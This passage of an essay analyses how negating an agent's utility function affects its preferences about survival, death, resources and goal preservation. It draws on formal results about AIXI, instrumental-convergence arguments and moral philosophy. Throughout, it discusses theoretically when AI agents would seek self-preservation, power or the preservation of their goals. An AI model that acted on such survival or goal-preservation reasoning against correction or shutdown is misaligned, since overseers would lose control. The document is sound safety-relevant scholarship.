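*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this using AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI maximizes expected total reward, averaging over all computable environments and giving simpler ones more weight. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses to model the environment may stop producing output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, for example, the agent has a 10% chance of dying.

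A missing observation brings no reward, so it adds nothing to the expected total. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 in every period, although nobody has put that 0 into the model. They then prove two results about an agent that knows its environment:

- If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately (Theorem 7).
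- If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

In the proofs, certain death is worth 0, and Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value. If no reward is negative, that value must be positive, so the agent prefers to live. If every reward is negative, any action that might keep the agent alive is worth less than 0, so the agent prefers certain death.

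Suppose an agent can live for three more periods with a reward r = 0.4 in each, or die now. Ignoring discounting, living is worth 1.2. The table compares three ways of changing the rewards. In the last column, we also apply the same formula to the reward of 0 for each period the agent is dead.

| Reward per period | Living | Dying, if death stays at 0 | Dying, if death's reward changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
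| r | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −r | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| r − 1 | −1.8 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 − r | 1.8 | 0 | 3 |

Negating the rewards makes the agent prefer death whether or not death's reward of 0 is negated too, because −0 is still 0. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes it prefer death only if death's reward stays at 0. If death's reward also falls by 1, both options lose 3 and the agent still prefers to live, because subtracting the same constant from every outcome's utility never changes a preference.

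An agent can have inverted values about life without wanting to die. With rewards of 1 − r and death at 0, the agent ranks everything that could happen during those three periods in the opposite order to the original agent. It differs from the negated agent because death stays at the bottom of its ranking.

Alexander and Hutter illustrate the difference between r − 1 and −r with slot machines. You should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0. Quitting corresponds to death, since it pays 0 whatever the machine does. If you cannot quit, subtracting a dollar from every payment doesn't change how you should play, whereas negating the payments usually does.

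Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. It can never observe its own death, so surviving always favours the hypothesis that the environment is safe over the otherwise identical hypothesis that it is risky. This argument depends only on what the agent observes, so it applies whether the agent wants to live or die. An agent that seeks death would therefore consider each further attempt less likely to succeed.

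One tentative proposal is to give advanced AI systems negative rewards as a safety measure, so that a system would destroy itself once it became capable enough. Its proponents acknowledge that such a system would be dangerous in its own way.

### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the interpretation behind these results. They know of no strong argument that AIXI's missing probability tends to match its chance of dying. It could instead represent ignorance about what happens next. They consider a maxmin agent, which values each policy by the worst of all the ways to fill in the missing probability.

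This changes what the negated agent does. Suppose the rewards in the three-period example could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent has no prediction about what follows one action. The worst case for that action is three rewards of 0, so the original agent prefers the option worth 1.2. After negation, the rewards lie between −1 and 0, and the worst case is −3. The negated agent therefore prefers the option worth −1.2 and avoids the action it would have chosen if the missing probability had meant death. Both agents choose the predictable option, as cautious agents with opposite values did when they had to bet on an urn.

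In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each risky action has a 1/2 probability of giving no reward and ending the interaction. The rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The next table extends the example to negated rewards and to the worst-case rule.

| Missing probability | Agent | Always safe | Always risky | Preferred policy |
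|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | original | 1 | 0.67 | safe |
| Death | negated | −1 | −0.67 | risky |
| Ignorance | original | 1 | 1.33 | risky |
| Ignorance | negated | −1 | −2 | safe |

If the missing probability means ignorance, the original agent's worst case is a reward of 1 in every remaining period, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. The negated agent's worst case is −2 in every remaining period. So how we interpret missing probability in an agent's predictions can determine which agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

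An agent can also assign a utility to every possible history, including those that end in its death. Negating its utilities then reverses its preferences about death along with all its others.

Negation can also affect how easily we can compute an agent's expected rewards. If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, a program can approximate a policy's value with estimates that only rise, since each newly discovered possibility can only add reward. After negation, the estimates only fall, and there is usually no program whose estimates approach the value from below. As with the shortest and longest routes, negation changes the computation but leaves the agent's preferences just as coherent.

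### Survival as a means to other ends

Even an agent that does not care about its own existence may need to survive to get what it wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would seek survival and resources for this reason. If this were true of every agent, then an agent maximising u and an agent maximising −u would both seek to survive.

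The next table compares an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants as few as possible. It shows how much each gains from surviving, measured in paperclips.

| Clips if the agent is gone | Clips it can bring about if it survives | Clip maker's gain | Clip preventer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 | 100 |
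| 0 | 10 to 100 | 100 | −10 |

Each agent wants to survive if it could improve on what would happen without it. If 50 clips would exist anyway, each would accept up to a 50% risk of its own worst outcome to stay in existence. If no clips would exist without the agent, the preventer gains nothing by surviving, and it prefers to end itself if staying in operation would make at least 10 clips unavoidable.

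Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives general conditions under which survival is at least as good as death for an expected-utility maximizer. An agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival then adds options without removing any, and adding options never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off, whether its utility function is u or −u.

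Survival is strictly better under every utility function that does not rank all outcomes equally only if the lottery that follows death lies in the interior of the set available to a survivor, meaning that the survivor can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose that without the agent there would be 0, 50 or 100 clips, each with probability 1/3, and that a survivor could bring about any lottery over these outcomes. The clip maker can then shift probability from 0 to 100, the preventer can shift it from 100 to 0, and an agent that wants exactly 50 clips can shift it from 0 and 100 to 50. If there would certainly be 50 clips without the agent, the agent that wants exactly 50 gains nothing by surviving.

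Tarsney's supposition fails for the agent whose utility is minus the number of years it exists. Whether it exists is part of the outcome it cares about, so it cannot survive, do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

Another way to defend the claim is to count utility functions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between finitely many states and receive a reward in each. One example is the video game Pac-Man, with arbitrary rewards in place of the usual score. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, only the final state matters. Dying leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps many others within reach. If dying is best under some reward function, swapping the rewards of death and one of the other final states makes staying alive best. Most, but not all, rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour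 survival.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, simplify the game to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to rank them without ties, and death comes first in two. Pairing each ranking with its reversal shows how the count bears on negation:

| Original ranking, best first | Reversed ranking | Which agent chooses death |
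|---|---|---|
| death, cherry, apple | apple, cherry, death | original |
| death, apple, cherry | cherry, apple, death | original |
| cherry, death, apple | apple, death, cherry | neither |

Two expected-utility maximizers with utilities u and −u can never both strictly prefer death to every way of surviving. If death ranks first or last among the outcomes, exactly one of them does. Otherwise, both prefer some way of surviving to death. With 1,000 outcomes, including death, and all rankings equally likely, death ranks first or last in 0.2% of them, so both agents want to live in the other 99.8%.

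A cautious agent with r(p) = p² and its negated counterpart can both prefer death to life. If life is a fair toss between utilities 0 and 100 and death has utility 40, both agents choose death, just as they both preferred a sure 40 to this toss earlier.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument from agents that maximize to other agents whose choices depend on the expected utilities of outcomes, such as one that always picks the worst outcome. That agent dies only when death ranks last, which happens in two of the six rankings.

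Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that an agent whose only goal is to kill itself has no reason to preserve itself. More generally, he proves that if two acts in a one-off choice have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each act. Whenever u favours one act, −u favours the other. So if we consider u and −u equally likely, we should consider the two acts equally likely to be favoured, even if one is surviving and the other is dying.

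This is consistent with the Pac-Man result, where u and −u can both favour staying alive because it leads to further choices. Gallow agrees that randomly chosen desires make an agent more likely to pick acts that leave it more choices later, but he denies that this amounts to a general tendency to seek survival or resources.

Resources raise the same questions as survival. Suppose there will be 50 clips unless an agent spends money, and each euro spent can add or remove one clip. With 20 euros, the clip maker can get 70 clips and the preventer can get 30, so both want more money. If money could only pay for making clips, the preventer would have no use for it. If an agent's utility is the amount of money it has, an agent with the negated utility wants less money.

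Gallow adds that a resource can be worth having without being worth pursuing. For example, an agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would only waste time by gathering resources. An agent with the negated utility function wants the milk to arrive as late as possible, and might gather many resources to ensure this. Tarsney also thinks the case for resources is weaker than the case for survival, because the assumption that a resource helps with every possible end is a considerable idealization.

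### What markets and competition select

The axioms do not require an agent to preserve itself, but competition might enforce this, since agents that do not look after themselves tend to disappear. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that intense competition among advanced AI systems might leave only those whose utility function is optimized for survival. The paper adds that there might be no single winning function, because an aggressive agent, for instance, does well among passive ones but may do badly among other aggressive ones.

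In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in markets and found only a weak connection between being rational and keeping one's wealth. Among traders who save at the same rate, those who accurately maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth do best in the long run, and other rational traders can lose everything.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and investors can bet any share of their wealth on each toss at even odds. An investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth bets 20% on heads every toss, and their wealth grows by about 2% per toss in the long run. An investor whose utility is wealth itself bets everything on heads every toss. This maximizes expected wealth, which is about six times the starting amount after 10 tosses, but the investor has only a 0.6% chance of having any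 money left by then. The negated agent dislikes wealth and gives its money away at the start.

Selection thus removes both the agent with utility u and the agent with utility −u, although both satisfy the axioms. An investor who bets 20% out of habit, without coherent preferences, does as well as one who bets 20% after calculating it.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save. They found that in markets where people can trade on every possible event and total wealth stays within limits, long-run survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. But the model assumes that all traders want to consume more, so it excludes any who prefer to consume less. Models of selection can predict which agents will still have wealth later, but losing wealth is a failure only for an agent that wanted to keep it.

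### Gewirth's argument from action

Some philosophers have tried to derive a requirement about survival from the nature of action itself. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth argues that every agent must value its own freedom and well-being, whatever else it values. By well-being he means the conditions a person needs to act successfully, starting with life and health. In outline, an agent must accept the following steps:

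1. I act voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. I therefore regard E as good, at least enough to act for it.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary for me to act for any purpose.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

Gewirth then argues that the agent must claim a right to these goods and grant the same right to all other agents. Critics have mostly attacked this part of the argument, but a negated utility function raises a problem earlier, at the fourth step.

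Suppose the agent's purpose E is to end its own existence. It can accept the first two steps, since it acts voluntarily and considers its purpose good. It can also accept the third, because it has to be alive and free enough to act in order to end itself. But the fourth step follows only in a limited sense, because the agent values its freedom and its life only as means, for as long as it needs them.

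Even this limited value depends on the agent having to do the job itself. If someone else is about to destroy the agent, its purpose will succeed without its help, so it has no reason to stay able to act. The third step is about what the agent needs in order to act for E, but the fourth requires a claim about what must be true for E to come about. These are usually the same, because most of our purposes depend on our own efforts. They differ here, as they did for the clip preventer when there would be no clips even without it.

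A defender of Gewirth can reply that agents have many purposes over time and should protect their ability to pursue future ones. This is good advice for most people, but an agent whose utility is minus the number of years it exists has no other purposes and does not expect to acquire any that it now cares about. Saying that it ought to care about purposes it might have later adds a requirement about what agents should want, which is the kind of assumption Gewirth hoped to avoid.

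A larger menu of options is never worse for an expected-utility maximizer, whether its utility function is u or −u, so both agents have reason to want the freedom to choose while they exist. But this doesn't give either of them a reason to want to exist for longer.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard gives a related argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons. Korsgaard thinks our reasons come from our practical identities, such as being a parent or a teacher. We need such identities because we are human, which for her means that we reflect before acting. She concludes that anyone who treats anything as a reason is committed to valuing their own humanity.

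Korsgaard's argument, unlike Gewirth's, does not treat the agent's capacities merely as tools. The agent that seeks its own destruction treats that goal as a reason to act, so if Korsgaard is right, it must value the capacity that lets it have reasons. But someone can value a capacity without wanting to keep it for as long as possible. People who knowingly die for a cause exercise their capacity to act for reasons, and few of us would say they don't value it.

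Immanuel Kant, on whom Korsgaard draws, went further and held that ending one's life to escape misery treats one's own humanity as a mere means. An agent with utility −u might well violate a prohibition like this. But establishing the prohibition requires the premise that valuing a capacity rules out destroying it. None of the axioms implies that premise, and an agent can rank its options consistently while rejecting it.

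In later work, Korsgaard argues that some principles are constitutive of action, meaning that nobody counts as acting without being subject to them. One might try to add a concern for one's own agency to these principles. David Enoch objects to this whole strategy in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that every agent must by definition have some aim. Someone without it can say that they don't mind being a "shmagent", who is not an agent but does nearly everything agents do. To show that they are making a mistake, we would have to give them a reason to be an agent. Likewise, even if playing chess necessarily involves trying to win, this gives me a reason to try to win only if I have a reason to play chess.

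The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. Anyone who asks why they should be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not by itself give a player a reason to care about its goal. The usual reply is also weaker than usual against an agent that is trying to end its own existence, because that agent can give up agency by ceasing to exist.

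Enoch's objection seems decisive for the question of negation. Something with the utility function −u could still compare lotteries, make plans and carry them out, and the four axioms would apply to it exactly as they did before the negation. This would be true even if we defined "agent" to include only those who value their own existence, so that nothing with the utility function −u counted as an agent.

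### Utility functions that refer to themselves

An agent might also want to preserve its utility function, which is usually as useful for maximizing −u as for maximizing u. The clip maker has a reason to resist becoming a clip preventer, because there would then be fewer clips, and a clip preventer has a corresponding reason to resist becoming a clip maker. Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards preserving those desires.

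Rationality does not seem to require an agent to preserve its goals, though. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left one of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing that button gives it the goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right one restores its first goal. The agent best achieves its current goal by letting its goals change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues more generally that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

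The signs can differ if a utility function assigns value to the agents that have it. Let N(f) be the number of agents that have the utility function f, and suppose u = N(u), so an agent with u wants as many agents as possible to have u. This definition refers to itself, but we can make it precise by saying that an agent has u if it runs a certain program. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text.

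The negated agent has the utility function −N(u). It wants fewer agents to have u, and it is not one of those agents itself. It therefore cares whether anyone has −u only as a means to reducing the number of agents with u. Putting the minus sign inside the definition gives a different function, v = −N(v). An agent with v wants as few agents as possible, itself included, to have v.

The next table shows how each agent ranks three changes, ignoring any further effects. In each case, the agent that changes comes to care only about tea.

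| Change | Agent with u | Agent with −u | Agent with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with u changes | worse | better | indifferent |
| An agent with −u changes | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| An agent with v changes | indifferent | indifferent | better |

So u assigns value to its own persistence and −u does not. Requiring this of every utility function would separate them, but it would also exclude the agent that cares only about tea, along with almost every ordinary set of values. We could instead require only that a utility function not assign value to its own disappearance, but both u and −u meet this requirement, and only v violates it.

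Even v does not make an agent incoherent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses moral theories that are self-effacing, meaning that people would do better by the theory's own standards if they stopped believing it. He argues that this does not show that the theory is false. Similarly, an agent with v can rank all lotteries by expected utility and satisfy every axiom. If it is the only agent with v, it does best by becoming an agent that cares only about tea, because v ranks highest the outcome in which no agent has v.
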